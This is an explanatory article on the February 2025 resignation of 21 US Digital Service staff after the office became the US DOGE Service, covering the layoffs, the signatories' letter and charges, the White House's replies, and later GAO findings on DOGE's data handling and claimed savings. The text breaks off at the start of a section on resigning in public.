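# The February 2025 resignation letter of 21 US Digital Service staff

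## The US Digital Service, its renaming and the February 2025 layoffs

On 25 February 2025, 21 employees of the White House technology office best known as the US Digital Service (USDS) resigned together and published a letter giving their reasons. Five weeks earlier, President Donald Trump had renamed the office the US DOGE Service and made it the base of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort associated with the businessman Elon Musk. The 21 wrote that they would not use their skills to support that effort, and the White House dismissed the letter. Their departure raises the question, much older than DOGE, of whether technical staff who object to their orders should resign, stay on, or refuse the orders without resigning.

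### What the service did

President Barack Obama created USDS in August 2014, after the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the government's website for buying health insurance. Its first administrator, Mikey Dickerson, left Google to run it. He recalled in Scripps News' *Inside DOGE's 'hostile takeover' of the US Digital Service* that the plan was to find other government systems that were "equally broken" and fix them quickly. He recruited mid-career and senior engineers from technology companies, most of whom took a large pay cut. They served on short-term appointments, according to *DOGE* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress.

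USDS staff did much of their work on loan to other departments, and by design the departments got the credit. The public knew Direct File, the free tax-filing website, as an Internal Revenue Service product, but one former employee told Scripps News that its first team came entirely from USDS. USDS staff also designed the State Department's tool for tracking passport renewals and engineered the site that directed people to COVID-19 vaccines. Slodysko and Tau (2025), in *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse*, reported for the Associated Press that USDS had influence in other departments because it acted for the White House, and that some of those departments' chief information officers resented outsiders in their systems.

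USDS staff checked other people's software as well as writing their own. About 15 of them worked at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) before January 2025. One, the security engineer Jonathan Kamens, described in *Protecting the privacy of our veterans* a review that he and two colleagues built for VA.gov, the website where veterans manage their benefits. Each team of contractors starting a project filled in a short questionnaire about its planned design, then met the three reviewers, who flagged whatever needed fixing. They found significant design or security problems in around 75% of projects, and Kamens inferred that a similar share of earlier projects had gone live with such flaws. The percentage is his own count, and he wrote about it after losing his job.

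### The executive order of 20 January 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025). Section 3 renamed the US Digital Service the United States DOGE Service, keeping the initials USDS, and put it under an administrator who reports to the White House chief of staff. It also created the US DOGE Service Temporary Organization within the service to carry out the president's "18-month DOGE agenda" and close on 4 July 2026. The service itself has no closing date. Agency heads had 30 days to form "DOGE Teams" of at least four employees each, and section 4 required them to give the service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

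The stated purpose, modernizing federal technology and software, was close to what USDS already did. Musk's name appears nowhere in the order.

The order also does not explicitly move the service out of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), where it had been since 2014. It provides only that the service "shall be established in the Executive Office of the President", which includes OMB. Amy Gleason, later the acting administrator, stated in sworn declarations that the service left OMB on the day of the order and became a standalone component. Her declarations appear in CREW's *Supplemental Appendix* (2025), a court filing by Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group suing for the service's records.

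The move mattered partly because of that lawsuit. The Freedom of Information Act covers OMB but not White House units that only advise the president, and on 6 March 2025 the service refused CREW's request for records on this ground. The New York Times' *How Elon Musk executed his takeover of the federal bureaucracy* (2025), based on more than 60 interviews, many of them anonymous, reports that Musk's advisers had seen this advantage beforehand. It says they were drawn more by the access USDS already had to computer systems across the government.

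Preparations started while Joe Biden was still president. Steve Davis, a longtime cost-cutter at Musk's companies, visited USDS with the transition team. Gleason, who had worked there before, rejoined on 30 December 2024 and recommended at least three engineers for jobs. The service didn't hire them then, but all of them joined after the inauguration. One former employee told Scripps News that USDS was "just a vessel" for the newcomers.

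### From the inauguration to mid-February

Some of the legacy staff at USDS, those who had worked there before the renaming, had guessed that DOGE would end up in their office. They thought the two groups might get along because both believed in bringing people from technology companies into government. One employee told Scripps News of "reasons for cautious optimism."

That evening all of them received an email from an unfamiliar address telling them to book a 15-minute interview for the next day. Some suspected a phishing attack. On 21 January they faced two or three interviewers at a time, mostly men in their twenties, who would not give their last names. When one employee asked her interviewer whether he held a security clearance, or was even a federal employee, he replied that the interview was one-way. A former employee told Washingtonian magazine that the first question was "What makes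 you exceptional?" and the last was "What do you think of DOGE?" In between, interviewers asked some people to name their best colleagues and others to name their worst.

The signatories later described these as questions about political loyalty. Itir Cole, who worked on public health software and has since resigned, told Scripps News that the interviewers wanted to understand ideology and never asked what her team's work had achieved. The questions that staff quoted directly are about DOGE and colleagues, and none mentions a party or a vote, but Slodysko and Tau reported that interviewers asked about politics. These descriptions come from people who were interviewed, and they agree closely.

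After the interviews, Musk's recruits worked separately from the legacy staff and barely met them. The legacy staff carried on with projects from the previous administration, out of what Cole called inertia. In about the second week, one employee joined a meeting and found half the participants missing because DOGE had cancelled the contract they worked under without telling anyone on the team.

In late January, federal employees also received a deferred resignation offer in a government-wide email headed "Fork in the Road", which invited them to resign and stay on the payroll through September. At USDS, managers or DOGE representatives (Washingtonian does not specify which) urged staff to accept but would not answer questions about the terms. One employee could not judge the risk of either accepting or staying, and turned the offer down because Musk wanted people to take it.

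Ted Carstensen, the deputy administrator under Biden, ran the service as acting head until he left on 6 February. For the next 19 days staff did not know who was in charge, and the White House would not say. A former employee recalled that Gleason sat in on staff calls during this period but did not speak as a leader. The White House announced her as acting administrator on 25 February, the day of the resignations.

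Starting at about 7 p.m. on Friday 14 February, employees found unsigned dismissal emails in their personal accounts. The emails cited restructuring and a changed mission, and said that "USDS no longer has a need for your services," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed*. The service's managers had received no list of those dismissed, so they called around to find out who was gone.

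The layoffs mainly affected designers, product managers, and human resources and contracting staff. Slodysko and Tau, who spoke to current and former employees, interpreted this as an attempt by Musk to keep technical talent. If they are right, DOGE had decided to keep the engineers who still had their jobs on 15 February.

The signatories, who were among the remaining staff, dated their integration into DOGE's work to Sunday 16 February, Good Morning America reported. The first contact that a former employee described to Washingtonian came two days later, when DOGE representatives attended a staff meeting for the first time since the inauguration. The representatives said they would meet every project team that week, but did not mention the people they had just fired.

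### The dismissal of Jonathan Kamens

Slodysko and Tau counted only one engineer among the roughly 40 people who lost their jobs that Friday. He was Kamens, the co-author of the VA.gov design review, who had joined USDS in 2023 after 30 years at technology start-ups in the Boston area. At VA he was the information security lead for VA.gov, which holds veterans' diagnoses, bank account numbers and Social Security numbers. His layoff email arrived at 8:54 pm. By his account, colleagues at VA had told DOGE more than once that the team could not do without him.

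Kamens believes he lost his job for his politics. He told the Associated Press that he had endorsed Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, on his personal blog and had criticized Musk in chats with colleagues. In an opinion article in The Hill, *I was fired by DOGE, but I am not a victim*, he wrote that he had emailed a private list of current and former USDS workers the night before the dismissals, looking for volunteers to speak at a rally organized by Federal Workers Against DOGE. He knew at the time that this was a risk.

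His explanation is plausible, because the office was trying to keep its engineers and yet fired one who was an outspoken critic. But the evidence is circumstantial. The message he received gave restructuring as the reason, in the same words that other employees saw, and no known document shows who chose the names or when. If the list was finished before the evening of 13 February, the rally email could not have been the cause, although the blog post and the chats still could have been.

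Kamens and VA also disagree about how much his removal mattered. He had been co-leading a year-long project to move VA.gov to a more secure cloud system, and his co-lead was among the 21 who resigned on 25 February. Nextgov/FCW's *Veterans Affairs loses cybersecurity migration project lead after DOGE layoffs* (2025) cites a person familiar with the work who estimated a delay of several months. The department's press secretary, Peter Kasperowicz, answered that VA had hundreds of cybersecurity staff, and disputed that "a single employee" who did not work for VA could affect its operations. The department's chief information officer had told a House hearing the previous November that it employed 360 information security officers, while an agency of its size would normally need more than 600.

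### How many people worked there, and how many lost their jobs

The White House did not answer reporters who asked how many people it had dismissed or how many legacy staff were left. The available figures come from employees, reporters and one court declaration, and include a count that Kamens gave to the Boston public broadcaster GBH.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
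| August 2024 | 230 | People serving at USDS, by its own report | GAO |
| Late 2024 | 200-plus | Total headcount | Nextgov/FCW |
| 20 January 2025 | "Upwards of 160" | Employees, according to unnamed staff | Scripps News |
| 14 February | 29 | Dismissals known to one employee | Nextgov/FCW |
| 14 February | About 50 | Dismissals, as one of those dismissed estimated | Nextgov/FCW |
| 14 February | About 40 | Dismissals | Slodysko and Tau |
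| 14 February | 41 | Kamens and 40 colleagues | GBH |
| 14 February | 44 | Dismissals, according to a former employee | Washingtonian |
| Before 25 February | About 65 | Staff left after the dismissals | Slodysko and Tau |
| 19 March | About 79, plus 10 on loan from other agencies | The whole US DOGE Service, including new hires | CREW |

The number of dismissals was probably in the low forties, since the later counts range from 40 to 44. The figure of 29 covered only the dismissals one person knew about, and 50 was an early guess.

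The reported staff totals are hard to reconcile. Subtracting 44 dismissals from 160 employees leaves about 116, some 50 more than the 65 Slodysko and Tau reported. The signatories wrote that a third of their colleagues had lost their jobs, but if 44 people were a third, nearly 90 should have remained. The deferred resignation offer probably accounts for part of the gap. A source in Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025) said the offer and the firings were reasons why nobody could tell how many legacy staff were left. Anyone who accepted the offer could stay on the payroll for months after they stopped working, so only some counts might include them. None of these reports gives the number who accepted. The earlier drop, from 230 in August 2024 to about 160 in January, is also unexplained, although an office that hires on short terms regularly loses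 people.

The figure of 79 comes from a second declaration, which the government filed on 19 March. Scripps News dated it to 14 March, but the declaration Gleason signed that day contains no headcount. The figure covers everyone the service employed directly, including Musk's recruits. If 65 legacy staff remained in mid-February and 21 of them resigned, at most 44 were left, and at least 35 of the 79 were newcomers. On those numbers, the service lost about three-quarters of its legacy staff, rather than the half suggested by comparing 160 with 79.

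GAO also cites a budget figure of 49 full-time equivalent employees for fiscal year 2025. Full-time equivalents measure hours worked over twelve months, so this figure does not show how many people were employed on any particular day.

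## What the letter said and why its signatories left

The 21 addressed their letter to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff and the nearest superior they could be sure of. Under the executive order, the head of the US DOGE Service reported to her, but staff did not know who that head was. *Former USDS Employees Exit DOGE Amid Sweeping Changes* (Simon, 2025) quotes their complaint that no one had been "identified internally as the official Administrator or leader of DOGE."

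### Publication and signatories

The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter and was the first to report the resignations, around midday on 25 February. POLITICO had the letter by that afternoon (Long, 2025, *Career employees resign from DOGE in protest of cuts*), and NPR and CBS News also obtained it. The full text appeared on the website of We the Builders, according to NewsNation's *21 staffers in office overtaken by DOGE resign*. The group had launched the site six days earlier and describes its founders as mostly former USDS employees (We the Builders, 2025), so it was sympathetic to the signatories. By one report, the letter was offline again the same afternoon, but its wording is still fairly clear because several newsrooms had their own copies and the passages they printed agree.

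The signatories did not list their names, but the news agency UPI gave their roles: eight engineers, five product managers, four designers, two people who were both engineers and data scientists, and two in operations. Steakin, Faulders and Scott (2025) reported in *21 employees of department renamed DOGE resign* that the office's head of IT was among them. DOGE had apparently tried to keep its engineers in the mid-February layoffs, but by UPI's count, about half of those who resigned eleven days later were engineers.

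### The oath and the charges against DOGE

The signatories began by writing that they had stayed committed to their work throughout the transition and "stood ready to partner with incoming officials," as quoted in NPR's *21 DOGE staffers resign, saying they won’t help ‘dismantle’ public services*. Each had left a senior job in the private sector for nonpartisan public service. They had sworn to uphold their oath to the Constitution "across presidential administrations," but said they could no longer do so at the US DOGE Service.

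This opening presents the objection as one to DOGE's conduct, not to the president who had won the election. One signatory told the Wall Street Journal's Thomas and Andrews, in *21 Civil Servants Working for DOGE Resign*, that the group's work had spanned the first Trump administration, the Biden administration and the current one. That was not true of every member, since at least one of the 21 had joined only about 18 months before.

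Federal employees swear to support the Constitution, but the oath does not specify which policies would breach it, so the signatories needed to show what DOGE had done. They accused it of "firing technical experts, mishandling sensitive data, and breaking critical systems," and added that this contradicted the stated purpose of the president's executive order, which was to modernize federal technology.

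The signatories had seen the firings themselves and called them indiscriminate. That word doesn't quite fit the pattern Slodysko and Tau found, since DOGE spared nearly all the engineers. It fits better if it means that DOGE ignored how well people worked. One signatory, who spoke to NPR under the initials D.K. because she feared retaliation, said her fired colleagues "had been performing exceptionally at their jobs."

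The signatories also predicted that the layoffs would harm the public. The people DOGE had fired were modernizing systems for Social Security, veterans' services, tax filing, disaster relief and student aid, and the 21 wrote that removing them "endangers millions of Americans." Nobody could have observed harm on that scale less than two weeks after the layoffs, but there was a plausible way for it to happen. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of USDS, told Nextgov/FCW that without the service the government would depend more on contractors and lose the ability to hold them accountable. The design reviews that Jonathan Kamens helped run at VA are an example of the kind of check Dickerson meant.

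The signatories also described the January interviews from experience. They knew that some interviewers had refused to identify themselves. CBS News' *21 DOGE staffers, whose employment predated Musk agency, resign* quotes their statement that the process "was designed to intimidate government employees", which is an inference about motive. Their claim that it created security risks takes less guesswork, because people with knowledge of sensitive systems were explaining their work to strangers whose authority they could not check. D.K. said in KZYX's *Former DOGE staffer explains her decision to quit* that she could not tell whether her interviewers worked for the government. A speaker called Milo, on WNYC Studios' *We the Builders*, described interviewers asking staff what they were working on and whether it was mission critical.

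The charge of mishandling data is harder to trace to anything the signatories saw. When NPR's host Ari Shapiro asked D.K. for an instance she had witnessed, she named the Social Security Administration. She explained that its records cover everyone who has ever been eligible, including people who died long ago, so being in the data does not mean that a person is receiving payments. She said, without saying how she knew, that DOGE was using the records incorrectly and that feeding them into other systems left them very insecure.

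Later in the same interview she was more cautious. She said it was "unclear" whether DOGE was following the government's usual privacy and security standards, and she spoke of a high risk of exposure and an opening for foreign actors. These are fears about what DOGE's access might lead to. According to Steakin and colleagues, the 21 had worked with Musk's team for only about ten days, which left little time to learn how it handled data. Some may have learned more from the agencies where they were on loan, but D.K. did not claim that, and she gave no example of a system that DOGE had broken.

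### What the signatories refused to do

The 21 said they would not use their skills to compromise core government systems, jeopardize Americans' sensitive data, or dismantle critical public services. An engineer could keep this commitment without resigning by refusing any such assignment, and D.K. did not describe receiving one.

They also wrote that they would not lend their expertise "to carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions." The word "legitimize" best explains why they left. An experienced engineer who stays at DOGE adds to its credibility even while working on something harmless, because outsiders see a respected technical team and assume that it approves of what the office does, or at least keeps it within bounds. An engineer can end that effect by resigning but not by refusing individual tasks, and resigning publicly also shows outsiders that the engineer does not approve.

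D.K. gave much the same reason. After the January interviews, she and her colleagues asked whether their projects should change, and the answer was "no comment." She kept working for as long as she could. The firings were her first tipping point, and the second came when she realized that DOGE would ask the remaining staff to become more involved in its activities, which she called "the antithesis" of what USDS had been founded on. She concluded that staying would "further legitimize DOGE and potentially cross extreme ethical and legal lines."

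She said "potentially," so by her own account she left before doing anything she thought was wrong. Leaving that early makes sense because by the time an improper order arrives, an engineer may already have explained a system to the newcomers or helped them get into it. But someone who leaves early has no such order to show skeptics, who have to take that person's word that the danger was real.

Shapiro also told D.K. that people might see the group as disaffected Democrats. She called that a gross mischaracterization. She said that USDS had done good work during Trump's first term and that its staff held a wide range of political views.

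### Eluthesen, Cole and Marshall

Naveen Eluthesen gave up his anonymity within days. *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency* (Goldman, 2025) identifies him as one of the 21, a former software engineer at Amazon and Twitter who had spent a year and a half at USDS. In a LinkedIn post giving his own figures, he wrote that he had helped millions of Americans keep their health insurance and hundreds of thousands keep their food stamps. He said this work saved taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars a year "without cutting programs or firing government workers."

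D.K. spoke mainly about data and the law, whereas Eluthesen objected to DOGE's methods, which he called "reckless, incompetent, and disrespectful," and predicted decades of harm. He did not dispute that the government should save money. If his figures are even roughly right, USDS was already doing what DOGE said it wanted to do, and DOGE was getting rid of the people who knew how to do it.

Itir Cole, who led the USDS team at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also resigned that month but was not one of the 21. Goldman places her resignation in the same week as theirs, but Cole gave 14 February as her last day in Healthcare Brew's *Meet two former federal health technologists whose work halted due to DOGE* (2025). That date fits her essay *I resigned from my job at the U.S. Digital Service*, in which she wrote that nearly all of her team lost their jobs on the day she resigned.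 After the "Fork in the Road" email, when she could see that cuts were coming, she had decided to leave. She told Healthcare Brew that she disagreed with Musk's "method of trying to find efficiencies."

Of the four accounts, hers gives the most detail about how losing staff could affect a public service. Her team was rebuilding software that 25 health jurisdictions use to track diseases such as hepatitis and tuberculosis, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Shrinking tech team endangers a nationwide disease tracking system at CDC* (2025). The old version, from 2003, could not keep up with laboratory results in Texas during the pandemic, and a backlog of about 350,000 tests built up. The team had finished the new version and was about to try it with a few jurisdictions when the team shrank from around 20 people to a handful.

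Cole thought the project would probably stall. The CDC responded that it was still bringing in the first few states and that DOGE staff were now supporting the system. The staff had shrunk because the CDC had fired probationary employees of its own, USDS staff had been dismissed, and others, including Cole, had resigned.

It is unclear whether Anne Marshall, the director of data science and engineering at USDS, signed the letter. She had previously spent 13 years in software engineering at Amazon. In a LinkedIn post announcing her resignation, she wrote that she did not expect DOGE to continue the office's work, based on what it had done so far. Ground News' *USDS Engineering Director Resigns* (2025) dates WIRED's report of that post to Wednesday 19 February, six days before the letter. Goldman places her announcement in the week of the letter and describes Eluthesen as "also among the 21,"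 which could be read as including Marshall. She may have announced her departure early and signed later, or left on her own.

### The case for leaving, and its cost

When DOGE took over the US Digital Service, it also gained the office's access to other departments. To use that access fully, Musk's team needed people who understood those departments' systems. The knowledge that lets an engineer repair a benefits system also helps someone extract its data or shut it down, so engineers who believed DOGE meant to do either had reason to withhold their knowledge altogether.

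They also had reason to think the newcomers did not see the danger. USDS veterans told Slodysko and Tau that they too had once been shocked by how government worked, and that many had come to understand why some things needed more care there than in a private company. Cordell Schachter, who had until recently been chief information officer at the Department of Transportation, said that a business owner who breaks things bears the risk, but that in government the things belong to "people who didn't sign up for that."

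The signatories did not know who ran the service, so they had no one to object to from inside. Goldman describes a meeting where nearly all USDS employees came with questions for Stephanie Holmes, who had introduced herself as DOGE's human resources representative. When one of them asked about future recruiting, she wanted to talk only about the deferred resignation offer, according to an employee who was there.

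The signatories' warning also applied to their own resignations. If losing 40 colleagues made critical systems less safe, losing 21 more people would presumably make them even less safe. A source familiar with the office told Nextgov/FCW that USDS projects were still running on 25 February but would stop or suffer because of the loss of technical staff. D.K.'s answer was that she "could no longer do good from the inside." That is a strong answer for anyone DOGE was about to move onto its own work, but a weaker one for someone whose project DOGE had left alone, as it had many projects until mid-February. One employee who had been at USDS since 2020 told Goldman that he would resign the following week, after finishing a project he was now running alone because DOGE had fired the rest of his team.

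The 21 had turned down the deferred resignation offer. By leaving in February they gave up about seven months' pay, so they were probably not just looking for a comfortable exit. The government made the offer on 28 January with a deadline of 6 February, which a judge extended pending a hearing on 10 February, according to a letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). The original deadline fell before the layoffs and before DOGE began drawing the legacy staff into its work. Those who let it pass may still have hoped to stay, although some probably just distrusted the terms.

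They also voiced support for colleagues who were staying. If an engineer's presence legitimizes DOGE, those colleagues were legitimizing it too, but the signatories evidently did not blame them for it. They seem to have thought that resigning was right for themselves, and to have accepted that someone with a project to protect or a family to support could reasonably stay.

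## How the White House and Musk answered, and what later evidence shows

The administration responded on 25 February 2025, the day of the letter, but none of its spokespeople addressed the charges about data or damaged systems. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, gave a one-line response, quoted by NPR: "Don't let the door kick you on the way out." Harrison Fields, her principal deputy, sent Nextgov/FCW a longer statement saying that DOGE was now part of the White House and that "leftover career bureaucrats who don't align with the President or DOGE" were not welcome in its mission.

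Elon Musk wrote on X, the social network he owns, that the Associated Press had published more fake news, but he did not dispute that the 21 had resigned. In the post, which Long quotes, he called them "Dem political holdovers who refused to return to the office" and said they "would have been fired had they not resigned." Katie Miller, whom CBS News identifies as a DOGE official, called them "full remote workers who hung Trans flags from their workplaces."

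At Leavitt's briefing, reporters pressed her for the name of the service's administrator, which the 21 staff had also wanted to know. She declined to give it "from this podium." She said the president had tasked Musk with overseeing DOGE, and that career officials and political appointees were helping to run it day to day. Later that day, a White House official identified Amy Gleason as the administrator.

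Gleason had already held the job for a week, according to sworn testimony cited in GAO's August 2026 report on DOGE's personnel. An official of the service testified that she became acting administrator on 18 February and that Steve Davis, Musk's longtime cost-cutter, had exercised authority over hiring for the temporary organization before then. If the testimony is right, nobody had told the signatories that they had a leader when they wrote their letter.

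### The administration's case

Fields's statement points to a better argument than Musk's or Miller's. The US DOGE Service has no statute of its own. Gleason told a court that it takes its structure and authority from Trump's executive order, and Obama also created the original office without an act of Congress. Its influence in other departments came from its closeness to the president. If one president can set up such an office to pursue his priorities, the next can give it new ones and staff it with people who support them. Voters can punish a president who misuses the office, but not an engineer who stays and quietly works against the policy.

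The 21 never claimed a right to do that. On this view, they acted properly by resigning, and Leavitt, though rude, was agreeing with them.

The argument applies to the office's purpose and staffing, but not to how DOGE handles personal records, because the Privacy Act and federal information security law bind every administration, and Trump's order granted access only as far as the law allowed. It also does not settle what Fields meant by aligning with the president. A president can expect staff to do lawful work they would not have chosen, but that is different from expecting them to share his politics. Fields's wording makes the signatories' account of the loyalty questions in January more believable.

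### Holdovers, remote work and the threat of dismissal

A political holdover is usually one president's political appointee who stays on under the next president. Fields, speaking for the same White House on the same day, called the staff career bureaucrats. Neither label fits people on short-term appointments very well. The service has said its positions last no more than four years, although GAO could not determine whether individual employees held such appointments. If the limit generally applied, nearly everyone there in February 2025 had joined under Biden, so "holdover" is fair in a loose sense.

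Musk had less basis for calling the staff "Dem political." USDS recruited engineers for their skills and operated throughout Trump's first term. Nobody can check how the 21 voted, since most remain anonymous. Jonathan Kamens, the Harris supporter whom DOGE had fired, was not one of the 21.

Musk's claim that the 21 would have lost their jobs anyway is more plausible for the product managers and designers among them than for the engineers. DOGE had spared nearly all the engineers in the February layoffs and then began meeting with the remaining project teams, which would have made little sense if it was about to fire the engineers too.

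Later departures give Musk's claim some support. GAO identified 127 employees of the service with the title of digital services expert or consultant, of whom 20 were still there on 16 January 2026. Even if all of the roughly 40 February dismissals and the 21 resignations came from this group, they would account for just over 60 of the 107 departures. GAO does not give reasons for the rest. Some people probably reached the end of a short appointment, took the deferred resignation offer or found other work. Still, a signatory who had not resigned would probably have been gone within a year.

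Musk connected the threat of dismissal to office attendance. On his first day, Trump had told agencies to end remote work but let their heads make exemptions, so an engineer who refused to come in could have lost the job even if DOGE found engineers useful. This would apply to the 21 only if someone had told them to return and they had refused. Neither Musk nor Miller offered evidence of this, and Nextgov/FCW and CBS News printed Miller's post without saying how many worked remotely. Some may well have, and it was also normal for staff on loan to other departments to work away from the service's own office. Miller's complaints about remote work and flags in the workplace fit together badly, since a fully remote worker's only workplace is home.

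### Evidence of mishandled data and broken systems

An incident at the Treasury before the letter supports the charge of mishandled data. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) describes how the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which processes payments for most federal agencies, let a member of Treasury's DOGE team view, copy and print data in three payment systems. The bureau also mistakenly let the employee create, change and delete data in one of the systems for a time, although GAO found no evidence of any changes. The employee sent payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encrypting it or getting approval, and left the Treasury on 6 February 2025.

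The bureau was also partly at fault. It had implemented five of the 14 security controls that GAO checked. It issued a laptop before the employee had agreed to its security rules, and it had not set up its software to block unencrypted payment data. GAO made six recommendations. The bureau agreed with three and took no position on the others. According to GAO, it had carried out none of the six by September 2026.

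The signatories were therefore right that someone in DOGE had mishandled sensitive data, although they gave no sign of knowing about this case. The person worked for the Treasury, not the signatories' office, and one improper transfer does not show a general practice.

There is less evidence for their charge that DOGE was "breaking critical systems." GAO looked for altered data in the Treasury payment systems and found none. At the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between workers and employers, the DOGE team asked for access to personnel systems, but GAO found no evidence that the team used them between 16 April and 25 July 2025. This finding does not cover a whistleblower's allegations about the board, which concern March 2025. GAO reported that an inspector general is investigating the earlier period.

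Evidence of harm from losing staff is stronger. In *DOGE vs. Civic Tech*, the public administration scholar Don Moynihan (2026) cites an inspector general's finding that DOGE's cuts at the Internal Revenue Service reduced the revenue collected from wealthy tax evaders. This finding is relevant to the signatories' warning about dismissing experts, but it does not show that a computer system broke.

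### Social Security data

D.K., the signatory who spoke to NPR, had named the Social Security Administration when asked for an example of misused data. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, made a far more detailed allegation in a whistleblower disclosure. He alleged that DOGE staff had put a live copy of a database with records on more than 300 million people in a cloud environment without independent security oversight. The agency replied that it kept the data in a secure environment walled off from the internet and knew of no compromise. Borges did not claim that anyone had broken in, so the dispute is mainly about whether the copy was adequately protected.

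Senator Gary Peters, the top Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, released a report in September 2025 accusing DOGE of uploading sensitive information to the cloud without proper safeguards, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. He wanted agencies to cut off its access to sensitive personal information until they certified that DOGE was complying with privacy and security laws, CyberScoop reported.

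The strongest evidence came from the Justice Department, which in January 2026 corrected its earlier statements to a federal court in Maryland, where unions were suing over DOGE's access to Social Security records. It disclosed that members of the Social Security Administration's DOGE team had shared data through an outside company's server that the agency had not approved, and that the agency could not determine exactly what they had shared. One team member had copied Davis into an email with an encrypted file, which the agency believed held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. The department also disclosed that a team member had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. It said the agency had not seen evidence that the group received any Social Security data.

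These disclosures are hard to dismiss as partisan, since the department was defending DOGE's access in the same case. They show that the signatories had good reason to fear what DOGE staff might do with the data. But the events took place in March 2025, after the 21 had left, so they do not show that D.K. was right about what DOGE had already done by February.

### What the agencies withheld

For most other agencies, there is too little evidence to support either side. Between March 2025 and September 2026, GAO asked six agencies which computer systems their DOGE teams could use and whether team members followed the security rules. Four reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, used for contracts, grants, personnel and finances. The systems contained personal information, but GAO could not establish whether team members had permission to view it or to change data.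 *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) details what each agency provided.

| Agency | Access to systems | Compliance with security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Various levels of access to eight systems | Six team members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training; no proof for the rest |
| Department of Education | Two of six team members had access; level not given | Five of the six signed the rules for using systems |
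| Securities and Exchange Commission | Some access; level not given | Two members had privacy and security training; one background check was under way and another dated from 2017 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Some access; level not given | No answer |
| Small Business Administration | No answer | No answer |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | No answer | No answer |

Missing paperwork does not prove that anyone broke a rule. For example, the remaining team members at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may have done the training even though the bureau sent GAO no record of it. But the agencies' answers do not show that they protected the data either.

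The lack of an answer from Veterans Affairs is particularly important because at least one of the 21 had worked there. The department's secretary said in February 2025 that its DOGE representatives were reviewing contracts, but GAO could not find out which systems they used.

Agencies gave several reasons for withholding records from GAO. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The bureau also complained of an "undue burden" and told GAO that its requests showed a lack of understanding of how the executive branch manages personnel. Democratic lawmakers had requested the audit, and the general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO had no authority to conduct one for a committee's ranking member, its senior minority-party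 member. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that two agencies challenged GAO's authority.

GAO answered that the law entitled it to the information whatever the agencies' reasons. It said it had routinely obtained similar records from these and other agencies for earlier cybersecurity audits, and had protected them as strictly as the agencies themselves must. That is a persuasive reply to the three agencies worried about confidentiality. The Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs offered no argument for GAO to answer.

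The agencies' refusals may reflect a general unwillingness to cooperate with GAO rather than an effort to hide something, since the White House also ignored GAO's requests for routine records such as proof of ethics training. Some evidence may no longer exist. Moynihan points to a footnote in which GAO reports that DOGE had eliminated records needed to check whether it had accessed sensitive systems.

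### DOGE's size, savings and formal end

GAO's August 2026 personnel report gives the fullest count of DOGE's staff at the White House. It lists 206 "DOGE personnel" who held positions in the Executive Office of the President between 20 January 2025 and 31 January 2026. At least 128 of them had left those positions by the end of that period. GAO counted everyone who worked at the service after its renaming, so the 206 include the 127 digital services experts and consultants, and probably also most of the people who resigned rather than work for DOGE. Without the 127, about 80 people remain. The count leaves out DOGE team members who worked only for other agencies, so DOGE's full size is still unknown.

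Fields had described DOGE's work as a "never-before-seen mission to make the government more efficient." DOGE measured its success in savings, which it listed on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. By July 2026 the page showed $110 billion from cancelled contracts, grants and leases, about half of the $215 billion that DOGE claimed overall. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) identifies serious problems with these figures:

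- DOGE did not provide enough information for GAO to verify how it had calculated 96% of the reported grant savings.
- It claimed $1.7 billion from a contract for computer services at military treatment facilities, but the Defense Department never cancelled or reduced the contract.
- Of the 264 leases listed, 108 were already on their way to termination when DOGE began.
- The page gave total lease savings of $113 million, but the individual entries added up to $53.5 million.

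GAO identified potential savings in its review of selected contracts. DOGE probably saved some money, but its published total does not reliably show how much. The service did not answer GAO's questions about its methods.

The temporary organization inside the service ended on 4 July 2026, as Trump's order required, and an official DOGE social media account announced that its formal mission was over. Mion (2026) reported in the Fox Business article *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* that the DOGE website had gone offline, but GAO found the savings page still online on 7 July.

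GAO noted that the permanent service's staff could continue working after the temporary organization closed. In late September Moynihan wrote that the service seemed to be inactive and that former DOGE staff had moved to other agencies. The White House has declined to release a review of what DOGE did. The service still has a website, but it lists no employees, and many of the projects on it are USDS projects from the Biden years.

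## Resign, stay or refuse: the debate over professional refusal

Later evidence gives the signatories good grounds for worrying about DOGE's handling of data, but people who share that worry can still disagree about resigning. The usual terms for this disagreement come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work. Hirschman also warned that when leaving is easy, those who care most about quality often go first, and the organization loses its best critics.

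The 21 staff members resigned and published their reasons. They could instead have stayed to finish their projects, stayed and refused particular orders, or left without complaining publicly.

### Resigning in public

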